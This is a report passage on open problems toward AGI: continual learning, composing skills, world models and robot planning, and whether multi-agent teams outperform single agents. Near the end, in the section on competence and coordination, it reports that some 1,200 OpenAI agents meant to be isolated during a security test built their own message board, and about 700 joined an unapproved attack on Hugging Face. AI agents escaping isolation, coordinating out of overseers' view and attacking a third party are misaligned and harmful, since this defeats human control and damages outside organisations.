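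Protecting a model from forgetting may also make it learn less. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Cartridges, small modules trained to stand in for a long text. The researchers gave each method facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, then asked about both these and facts that had stayed the same. Cartridges largely preserved the unchanged facts, but averaged 0.8 points below the original model on the changed ones.

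### Skills that work alone but fail together

One attractive solution is for an agent to learn one skill at a time, store each as a separate module and combine them as needed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this approach. Each skill was a block of 20 learned input vectors placed in front of the text, while the model stayed frozen. One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped each pair of neighbouring digits, so applying it next would give 66747328. Other skills edited a name or a total in a record.

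Nearly all the skills worked well alone. When the researchers put two blocks in front of the same input and asked for the combined result in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on any of the seven models. Accuracy was between 88.2% and 100% when the model applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second in another call. The extra call adds computation, so the comparison isn't equal, but an agent can usually make a second call.

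Training a skill alongside its partner blocks raised median accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3% on two of the models, but it helped only with those partners. When the researchers replaced them with blocks that had learned the same operations separately, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone.

Repairing a combination of skills could also destroy one of them. After training on eight examples of the combined task, the edited skill's median accuracy when used alone was between 0.9% and 23.0%. Rehearsing the original skill during training kept this accuracy at 88.9% or higher, but took twice as many examples. Even successful repairs transferred poorly to other combinations. On the smallest model, repaired skills reached 90.4% accuracy in the combinations used for training and 10.4% when paired with a first skill left out of training.

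These were small open models with at most 7 billion weights, and most agents store their skills as text or code. On the 7-billion-weight model, written instructions for record editing came within 10 points of the two-call result on 17 of 29 pairs, better but still unreliable. Checking combinations of skills is difficult in practice because there are so many. A library of 100 skills has 9,900 ordered pairs, before counting longer sequences.

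### Updating the weights while the model is in use

A system can also change its model's weights as new material arrives. In-place test-time training does this for each input and then resets the weights, while other methods keep the changes. Self-distillation trains the model on the new material while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rewards correct answers.

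*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared these on the changed Wikipedia facts and on a much noisier problem, predicting from a company's annual filing whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days.

| Method | Changed facts | Annual filings |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Accuracy on future years rose to about 62% |
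| GRPO | 1.6 points above the original model on average | Accuracy fell on past and future years |
| In-place test-time training | Little change | 47% on average, no better than the original model |

Self-distillation was also the only method that ended a sequence of three unrelated tasks at or above its starting score on all three. Its pull towards earlier answers seems to have done harm when facts changed, since the method damaged knowledge that should have stayed the same. GRPO did better when there were clear right answers but learned from noise when the reward was unreliable. Resetting the weights after each input prevents forgetting, but also any lasting learning.

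The 62% needs some caution because the average covers fewer future years as training moves forward, so part of the rise may reflect which years were left. All these results come from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, and the methods could rank differently on a larger model.

*In-Cell Learning* tries to solve the certification problem by restricting updates so that the released file stays the same. Even if this works, buyers would still have reason to retest the model, because any update that teaches it something must change some of its answers.

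### Architectures with built-in memory

Google's Titans design gives the model a memory that is itself a small neural network. The memory network's weights change as the model reads. In simplified form, the update is

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M is the memory's weights, x_t is the new input, and ℓ measures how badly the memory predicted that input. A more surprising input produces a larger gradient ∇ℓ and so changes the weights more. The constant η sets the speed of learning, and α makes older contents fade.

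Google's nested learning, announced in late 2025, extends this to several speeds. Fast parts of the network handle the immediate context, slower parts store more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. The brain appears to use a similar division. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons with little overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually.

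According to IBM, Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. Hope and Titans also beat several rival designs at finding a single fact planted in a long text. But this tests recall, and an agent could pass without getting better at its work. Goodhart says the results do not solve forgetting, though updating at several speeds may reduce it.

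### Learning from few examples

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best available comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra, in the harness that kept its reasoning, usually needed fewer actions than the human standard. At least one model can therefore learn small games with fixed rules from about as little experience as a person. *Continual Learning Bench* has no human scores, so nobody can say whether a gain of 25.4% is poor compared with what a new employee would achieve.

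The initial training is far less efficient. Someone who read 20,000 tokens an hour for eight hours every day would get through about 4.7 billion in 80 years, while developers train large models on trillions. The comparison is rough, since people also learn from sight, touch and conversation. Goodhart describes human learning as slow and repetitive.

Adding single facts to a trained model's weights is also difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on twenty invented facts, one after another. The models recited a new fact more easily than they used it, whereas a person who hears once that an office has moved can usually work out where to send the next letter. Varied examples helped the models more than strict repetition. Some forgotten facts still affected the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, which suggests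 that part of the forgetting was a failure to retrieve information the models still held.

### Whether this is the main gap

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has repeatedly named continual learning and memory among several abilities that AGI still needs. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he named them again in April 2026, along with more reliable reasoning. In an earlier interview quoted in a forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he also listed hierarchical planning and inventing scientific hypotheses.

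The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers it more important. According to Transformer, he called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Khoja and Hiscott, who wrote with input from Hendrycks, also consider it the hardest gap to close.

The essay *Continual Learning* argues that storing information may not be enough for learning. A home robot with a good database could look up which plants it watered last week. To learn from the experience, it would also have to get better at caring for plants it has never seen.

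Some argue that a system may not need to learn as people do. Retrieval can supply facts, a long context can hold the current project, and developers can periodically train a new model on what earlier ones encountered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". In an interview quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, he suggested training models specifically to learn within their context, perhaps with weight updates along the way. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but none of the 2026 tests described here shows one.

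Retraining is the least tested part of the reply. It could teach models general lessons every few months, but one company's private procedures may never reach the training data, and an employee who needs a correction today can't wait for the next model. The results with Qwen3-8B also suggest that a method good at adding skills may be bad at replacing facts.

A fair test would give the same unfamiliar job, for months, to an agent, a copy of that agent whose memory is wiped before each task, and new human employees. The results would support Patel's side if people kept improving while the agent levelled off despite good notes and a long context. They would support Amodei's side if an agent with fixed weights, or one retrained every few months, reached the level of an experienced employee, dropped outdated rules when the job changed, and kept its older skills.

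Hendrycks and colleagues' memory test cannot settle this, because it is run without tools and the reply depends on them. A high score on a single long project cannot settle it either, because it may only show that the project fitted in the context window. For now, the gain of 25.4% supports Patel's view, though it comes from models that have since been replaced and from sequences of tens of problems, not months of work.

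## Models of the world, perception and physical action

Experience is most useful when it lets a system predict what an action will do before taking it. Researchers call an internal representation that makes such predictions a world model. Hassabis counts world models among the things AGI still needs, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*. People wrote the General Problem Solver's world model by hand, specifying the effect of every operator. Researchers now try to build systems that learn the effects of actions from video and from records of actions.

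### Planning by prediction

A planner with a world model predicts the result of each possible action, measures how far that result is from the goal, and chooses the action whose result is closest. Suppose a robot has to carry a metal cup along a ruler. The cup is at mark 0, the robot's magnetic gripper is at mark 3, and the goal is to have both at mark 5. The gripper can move one mark left or right, or stay where it is, and it picks up the cup when it touches it. The distance from the goal is the gripper's distance from mark 5 plus the cup's distance from mark 5.

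| First action | Predicted gripper and cup | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 and 0 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Stay | 3 and 0 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Right | 4 and 0 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

A planner that looks one step ahead moves right twice and then stops at mark 5, since any further move would increase the distance, so it never fetches the cup. Looking six steps ahead would solve this, because three moves left and three right bring the gripper and cup to mark 3, at a distance of only 4. But there are 3⁶ = 729 sequences of six actions, and each extra step triples the number. Setting an intermediate goal takes much less computation. If the planner first aims to get the gripper to mark 0, every move left is an improvement, and looking one step ahead is enough.

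Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, use the same procedure on a real robot arm. The system turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into arrays of numbers, z and z_g. It then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here P is the world model's prediction after *T* actions, s is the gripper's current position, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. An action consists of seven numbers, for movement, rotation and grip, so the planner can't list every option. It samples 800 at random, samples again around the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out one action, takes a new picture and plans again, which corrects many small errors. In one reaching test the correct move was 10 cm, and the move that scored best under the model was about 5 cm in the same direction.

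### JEPA and prediction without pixels

V-JEPA 2 is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts an abstract description of a scene instead of its pixels. A model that predicts pixels uses much of its capacity on details nobody can predict, such as where every leaf on a tree will be in the next second. A JEPA can learn a description that leaves out those details and keeps predictable ones, such as the path of a thrown ball.

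During training, the procedure hides parts of a video and minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The encoder E turns the visible part x into numbers, Δ marks the hidden places, and the predictor P estimates the encoding of those places. The target comes from applying Ē, a slowly changing average of the encoder, to the full video y. The symbol sg means that training does not adjust the target directly. Without a precaution like this, training could lead to what researchers call collapse, where the encoder gives every video the same description, so its predictions are perfect but useless.

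*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents it more simply, by adding a penalty when the descriptions are not spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million weights and plans in under a second. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object in a test video suddenly jumped to another place, but much less when a colour suddenly changed, so it had apparently learned that objects do not jump from place to place. However, it plans only over short horizons, and it did worse than its rivals in the simplest environment, two connected rooms.

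V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, followed by under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, went much further with the robot data, using 6,692 hours with recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. Their largest predictor has 8 billion weights. They found that prediction error falls with training computation C according to

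L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where E is the error that no amount of computation removes and the other constants come from fitting the data. Such a formula lets a laboratory estimate how good a larger model will be before paying for it. Lower prediction error also went with more successful planning. In a simulated kitchen, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve tasks that involved handling objects. On a real arm, models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping something, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

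### Genie and generated scenes

Google DeepMind's Genie models draw the pixels of a place that a user describes in words, generating it frame by frame as the user moves around. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report 24 frames a second at 720p, with scenes that stay consistent for a few minutes. According to The Decoder, the model bases each new frame on up to a minute of earlier ones, or about 1,440 frames at 24 a second. A user can also type in a change, such as new weather, which NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* presents as a way to explore what-if scenarios.

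These figures describe how a world looks and how long it lasts, not whether a dropped glass would fall at the right speed or break realistically. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, says it is unclear whether realistic generators capture physical laws reliably enough to help with planning.

The most direct evidence comes from a different generator, Nvidia's Cosmos, which Assran and colleagues adapted to the same robot arm as V-JEPA 2. It reached a target position in 80% of trials but never picked up a cup or box and put it somewhere else. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, so the planner could try only a tenth as many options. The comparison is a little unfair to Cosmos, which wasn't built for this purpose, and it doesn't directly test Genie. But it shows that a model that produces convincing video can still be poor at guiding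 action.

### Dreamer and practice inside a simulation

The Dreamer agents learn a world model to predict an environment from recorded experience, then practise inside its predictions, using reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever earns reward there. By the time they act in the real environment, they have learned which action to take in each situation and no longer need to search. The risk is similar to that of an imperfect verifier, since an agent can learn a trick that works only because the model's predictions are wrong.

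Researchers have long used collecting diamonds in the game Minecraft as a test, because it takes a long chain of tools and materials in a world that is different every time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported the first system to collect diamonds from scratch without human examples. The system needed up to 100 million steps of play.

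Dreamer 4 matters more for physical work than its predecessor because it can learn without practising in the real environment, and a robot can't practise a task 100 million times. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that the agent found diamonds in Minecraft after learning from recordings and rehearsing inside its world model, with no practice in the real game. It used a hundredth of the data of VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, and did better than agents that only copied the recorded players. But it reached a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

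### What robot arms can do

The results below all come from Franka robot arms, which are common in laboratories, working in places the systems had not seen during training. "Pick and place" means picking up one object and putting it down at a chosen spot.

| System | Task | What it received | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Grasp | One goal picture | 65% | 25% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Pick and place | Goal picture and two intermediate ones | 80% | 65% |
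| V-JEPA 2 | Pick and place | One goal picture | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2 with two-level planning | Pick and place | One goal picture | 70% | 60% |
| Octo | Pick and place | One goal picture | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Pick and place | Instruction in words | 68% | 36% |

The first two rows come from Assran and colleagues, who ran ten trials in each of two laboratories. The others come from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which reports 50 trials per object.

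V-JEPA 2's fall from 80% to 0% is an example of the ruler problem in a physical task. To fetch the cup, the arm has to move away from the state shown in the final image, and the planner does not plan that movement unless someone supplies an image of the grasp. The two-level planner produces its own intermediate goals. One world model predicts over segments of up to four seconds, and its first predicted state becomes the target for a second model that plans individual movements. Using two levels also raised success at opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

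Newer designs have improved on this kind of planning, at least in simulation. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that represents a scene as separate objects. On 108 robot-arm tasks in the REALM simulator, it succeeded 86% of the time, against 35% for a later version of V-JEPA 2. It also placed objects correctly in 77% of cases where that version always failed. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) combines a world model with a network that proposes sensible actions. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, it raised success from 29% to 90% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, but only from 11% to 46% on long tasks.

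These tasks are simple for an adult, who can move a cup across a table in a few seconds, almost every time, after seeing the table once. V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place routine has 18 steps, and at 16 seconds of planning per step, it takes nearly five minutes to plan. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The tests are far simpler than installing a boiler, which would involve hundreds of such movements, most of them in tight spaces. Even at 99% reliability per movement, a job with 200 movements would be completed without an error only 13% of the time.

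Robots need to recover from errors, and their ability to do so depends heavily on the recordings they were trained on. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) describes tests in which the robot model π0.5 and its predecessor did not try again after a failed grasp, because their training recordings contained no second attempts. The paper's own model, which had also learned from videos of people, reopened the gripper and tried again. In ten trials of picking up a banana, though, both it and π0.5 succeeded only about half the time.

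### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. He raised $1.03 billion when the company had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he presented large language models as a dead end at a conference in July. He accepts that they are useful, particularly for writing code, but told Wired that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

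LeCun argues that intelligence exists to help an animal or person act in the physical world, which requires predicting what its actions will cause. He considers text a poor source for learning this because people rarely write down what everyone can see. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. At about two megabytes a second, the child's eyes have delivered about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large model, and the child has learned from it how to pour a drink.

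He thinks using the same training method on video would not solve the problem. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite, but the possible next frames of a video are practically endless. Most of the differences between those frames don't matter, so he favors predicting abstract descriptions instead.

He has also argued that generating an answer token by token lets errors build up, which may partly explain why reasoning models collapsed on Apple's larger puzzles. This is the weakest part of the case, because reasoning models can notice and correct mistakes, and because world models have the same problem. Assran and colleagues list accumulating errors as one of the main limits on V-JEPA 2's planning.

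### Do language models have world models already?

Predicting text well may require a model of what the text is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small network to predict the next move from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A second network could work out the position of the pieces from the first one's internal activity. When the researchers altered that internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. So the network was using a model of the game that it had built from sequences of symbols alone.

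Such a model can also be faulty even when its predictions in familiar cases are accurate. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi journeys through New York. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that do not exist, and they became much less reliable when forced to take a few detours.

These experiments show that predicting sequences can produce a world model, and the program GPT-6 Astra wrote to predict an unfamiliar game shows that a current system can build an accurate one on purpose. But Othello and the ARC-AGI-3 games have exact rules and a small number of possible states, unlike physical events such as a wet glass sliding off a tray.

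The evidence on physical scenes is older and less favourable. Meta's IntPhys 2 tests whether a system can tell if the events in short videos are physically possible. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the human average. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close these gaps, whereas LeCun expects that new architectures will be needed. These scores predate the leading models of 2026, so they can't show that the weakness remains. The near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that it has gone either, because that test uses coloured grids without depth, shadow or weight.

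Robots offer a more practical test, because π0.5 grew out of a model trained on language and images and V-JEPA 2 did not. The two performed about equally on the cup task, with success rates of 68% and 70%. On the box task, the two-level JEPA planner succeeded 60% of the time, against 36% for π0.5, with about 1/77 of the training data. This is only weak evidence for LeCun's view. The 50 trials were five repeats of ten arrangements, and the repeats usually had the same outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to ten. The JEPA planner also received a picture of the exact result, which provides more information than a sentence does.

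The evidence supports a narrower claim than either position. Training on text produces usable models of rule-governed environments, but nobody has shown that it produces good models of physical ones. Companies no longer rely on text alone, and LeCun's position may have softened too. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* notes that his company now presents world models as complementary to language models, whereas he had earlier stressed the opposition between them.

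### Can cognitive and physical intelligence be separated?

Several definitions of AGI count only cognitive tasks, which assumes that thinking can be separated from physical skill. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts this. Her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies in AI research. It cites work in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that the brain's systems for thought are closely linked to those for perception and movement, and that people build abstract ideas from bodily ones. English speakers, for example, describe understanding an argument as grasping it and affection for a friend as closeness.

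Mathematics is the clearest evidence against a strong version of the view that intelligence requires a body. GPT-6 Astra has no body, yet it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It may have learned the parts of human thinking that come from bodily experience by training on human text, but that would still mean a system can acquire them without a body.

Her doubt is more persuasive when desk work concerns physical things. A customer might send a video of a leaking boiler and ask which valve to close. Answering is a cognitive task by any of the definitions, but it requires predicting how the water and metal will behave. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills from their test but include visual processing, and Khoja and Hiscott treat intuitive physics as part of visual processing. This puts the boundary between understanding a movement and making it. Testers can apply that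 boundary, but a system that scored well only on text would not meet the definition.

Researchers don't yet know whether a system can gain that understanding without acting. V-JEPA 2 suggests that watching supplies most of it, since robot recordings amounted to less than 0.01% of its video. But it could not plan at all until it was trained on those 62 hours of recordings, which came from people steering a real arm. If harder physical judgements need much more experience of that kind, companies that leave robotics until later will not reach even a purely cognitive AGI. If they don't, a system could meet Legg's or Hendrycks's definition while robots still drop cups, and predicting the future of plumbing or nursing from an announcement of AGI would require separate evidence about robots.

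## Many AI agents working together

Several specialized AI systems working together could do more than any of them could alone. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a general account of advanced AI, called Comprehensive AI Services, on this idea. He argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services as needed. The collection as a whole would have general ability, though no single service would need it.

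### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply similar reasoning to today's agents and suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. An agent that is bad at a task passes it to one that is good at it, or splits it among agents suited to each part. A harness built for one field tends to make an agent better there and worse elsewhere, so ordinary product development already produces specialists.

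Agents also need to find and use one another, and two shared standards help. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to reach tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives them a common way to message one another. Without such standards, developers would have to write a separate connection for each pair of products.

How dense the network becomes depends on what it costs to use another agent. Suppose a company's usual model does a job for $2 and succeeds 98% of the time, while an outside specialist charges $0.20 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the company can recognise a failure and try again, the average cost of a success is

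(c + t) / p

where *c* is the price, *p* is the success rate and *t* is the extra cost of finding and connecting to an outside agent for each attempt. The usual model costs 2/0.98 = $2.04 per success. The specialist is cheaper as long as *t* is below about $1.43. Above that, the company does everything with one model and the network has no link there. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a sparse network while these costs stay high, and possibly a very rapid spread of agents if shared standards bring them close to zero.

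Software can already connect agents that were built separately. In *AgentCo-Op*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave their software a research question and the code of two biology agents, one for analysing gene activity in tissue and one for interpreting lists of genes. The software put each agent in its own container and set the format of the results passed between them. The first agent compared 576 cells from one part of a developing human heart with 5,685 from other parts, and the second interpreted the genes that differed. There was no reference answer to check the results against, so the trial is better evidence that the agents can be connected than that their joint analysis was right.

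### Coordinators, debates, tournaments and markets

The most common arrangement is a coordinator with workers. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate it with a financial report. With some made-up figures, it could go like this:

1. The coordinator asks a search agent for a company's last two annual reports.
2. It sends the reports to an agent that reads documents, which returns revenues of €400 million and €460 million.
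3. It sends those two numbers to an agent that can run code, which calculates growth of 15%.
4. The coordinator writes the summary.

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, criticise one another's answers and then vote or let a judge decide. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same errors. If all three fail on the same questions, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

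A tournament suits problems with many possible answers, such as explanations for an experimental result. A judge compares the hypotheses in pairs, and the system revises the winners and enters them again. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, ranks hypotheses with the Elo ratings used in chess. A player rated R_A should beat one rated R_B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. The judge can make mistakes, so a persuasive but false hypothesis can rank first.

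In a market, an agent advertises a task and others offer to do it at a price. No agent needs a complete list of who can do what, which makes this the easiest arrangement to extend to agents from many companies. The market depends on buyers being able to check the work, or at least on sellers having a reputation to lose.

### How messages and errors multiply

If any agent can contact any other, a group of *n* agents has n(n−1)/2 possible channels, which is 6 for 4 agents, 45 for 10 and 4,950 for 100. If the agents communicate only through a coordinator, there are n − 1 channels, or 99 for a group of 100, but the coordinator has to handle 99 workers within a limited context window.

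Agents may use few of these possible channels. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how token use changed with group size on web programming tasks. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. That doesn't make eight the ideal team size, because total token use kept rising as groups grew and the measure doesn't account for the quality of the software.

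Agents also pass errors through the same channels. If the document agent in the example mistakes a nine-month figure of €345 million for the latest year's revenue, the code agent will correctly calculate a fall of 14%, and the coordinator will report that a growing company is shrinking. The code agent can't notice the mistake because it never saw the annual report. Small error rates compound as they do over a long proof, so a chain of twenty handoffs, each right 95% of the time, is right only 36% of the time. A check at each handoff that corrects four errors in five would raise this to 82%.

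Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the loss of information more formally. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message written from that context. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information one thing carries about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal single agent with the full context does at least as well as an agent that sees only the message. Real models fall short of that ideal when the context is long or cluttered, and a good summary may then be more useful than the original. This may be why separate contexts helped in some of the trials by Piriyakulkij and colleagues.

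### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, published in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and reasoning budget. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent for three of the kinds of team on five of the benchmarks.

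| Task | Single agent's success | Isolated agents | Coordinator and workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news and regulations while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations, without waiting for each other. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, require making objects in a fixed order. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team with a coordinator split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Their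 messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

Across all results, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, but the results differed so much between tasks that this average is of little use for choosing a design.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. In their regression, the term for this effect was no longer reliable once they allowed for having only six benchmarks, and debate still helped on office tasks where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. They also report that isolated agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. These figures are easy to misread because they measure the extra computation caused by failures. Isolated agents failed 63% of tasks,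 only 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

The reasoning budget averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, which leaves very little for each agent when several share it. The small budget may therefore explain part of why multiple agents did worse on sequential tasks. They would plausibly still do worse with a larger budget, because more tokens don't make a fixed sequence of steps easier to divide.

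Tran and Kiela found a similar pattern on questions that require linking several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a book's author and then that town's population. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team at equal reasoning budgets. The single agent was the best, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% and the debate team averaged 38.0%. In many earlier reports of gains from teams, the teams had used more computation than the single agent.

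### Teams on long, open-ended tasks

Teams do better on newer tests, which give agents hours to work on problems where a program scores each attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), ten agents posted their attempts and scores on a shared forum. On one task, the team averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents working separately for the same time scored 69.1. Teams also won on seven of the other eleven tasks. Both groups used the same amount of computation, so the gain had to come from what the agents told each other.

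Adding a manager to those teams made them perform worse, though it had helped on financial analysis. A likely reason is that a manager assigning work on an open problem can't know in advance which approach will succeed and may rule out good ones, while it is clear from the start how to divide up a financial report.

Agents without a manager can duplicate one another's work. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) describes teams of small models that tried few different options and did worse than random search when they all chose what to examine at the same time. When they chose in turn, they did about as well as a team with a coordinator, so much of the coordinator's benefit may have come from making the agents take turns.

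The benefit of extra agents also depends on what they do. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) paired a lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol with up to sixteen cheaper workers. Adding workers to plan kept improving the results, but adding workers to write or check code stopped helping after four. With sixteen planners, the mixed team came within 1.4 points of a team using only the expensive model and cost 70% less. Each team size was run only once, so small differences mean little.

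Communication doesn't keep a team improving indefinitely. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel raised the average best score on one programming contest by 21% but did not help on a task of improving a small language model's training. Teams that shared results also levelled off. On a third task, a team whose agents periodically dropped their old sessions and started afresh finished 15% ahead of ordinary parallel agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks, and that scores kept rising, but by less and less.

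### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer an economic model of why some groups can grow and others cannot. It separates competence, which is skill at the tasks themselves, from coordination, which is skill at working with others. In their example, the output per member of a team of *m* is

L · e^(φm/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the team's competence and *c* its average coordination. The middle term is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off (φ is 1.75). The last term is the balance between building on colleagues' work and spending attention on them. As long as *c* is below 1, output per member peaks at a team size of

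m* = φ/(1 − c) − 1

The best group size is 6 when *c* is 0.75, about 57 when it is 0.97, and 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is above 1, there is no best size, because every new member makes all the others more productive.

Under the formula, the best team size doesn't depend on competence. If AI agents became ten times as competent, teams of the same size would produce ten times as much. Agents with ordinary task skills but coordination above 1 could form a single giant firm if there were enough demand for its output.

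In the same model, a team of identical copies is no more competent than one of its members. Suppose a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the team's average skills, so each alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Two copies of the coder also have 1.8. But the coder and the writer together average 5 on both skills, so their competence is 5, which Imas and colleagues call mosaic intelligence. This is a small example of the patchwork hypothesis, and it explains how a group of different people could outperform an AI system that is better than the average person.

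Nobody has measured *c* for AI agents. The authors say that their scenarios aren't forecasts and that the formula in this example is somewhat ad hoc. The diminishing returns from a hundred copies of Opus 5.5 look like the effect of a *c* below 1, but a benchmark score isn't a quantity of output, so they can't establish that. In theory, copies of a model have advantages over people, since they can exchange complete working files and don't compete for promotion.

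Imas and colleagues think that present systems coordinate badly. They cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. Their other main example supports this view less clearly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test set up their own message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that nobody had approved. Imas and colleagues point out that the agents were acting on false beliefs about the test and neglecting their assigned tasks. But the fact that 700 agents organised a joint operation without a manager is also evidence of considerable ability to coordinate.

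### Would a network count as one general intelligence?

Tomašev and colleagues would call a group of agents a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough fields to meet a standard of general intelligence. This is consistent with judging an AI product as a whole, including its harness. Such a group could also meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, since it makes no difference to an employer whether one model or a thousand agents did the work.

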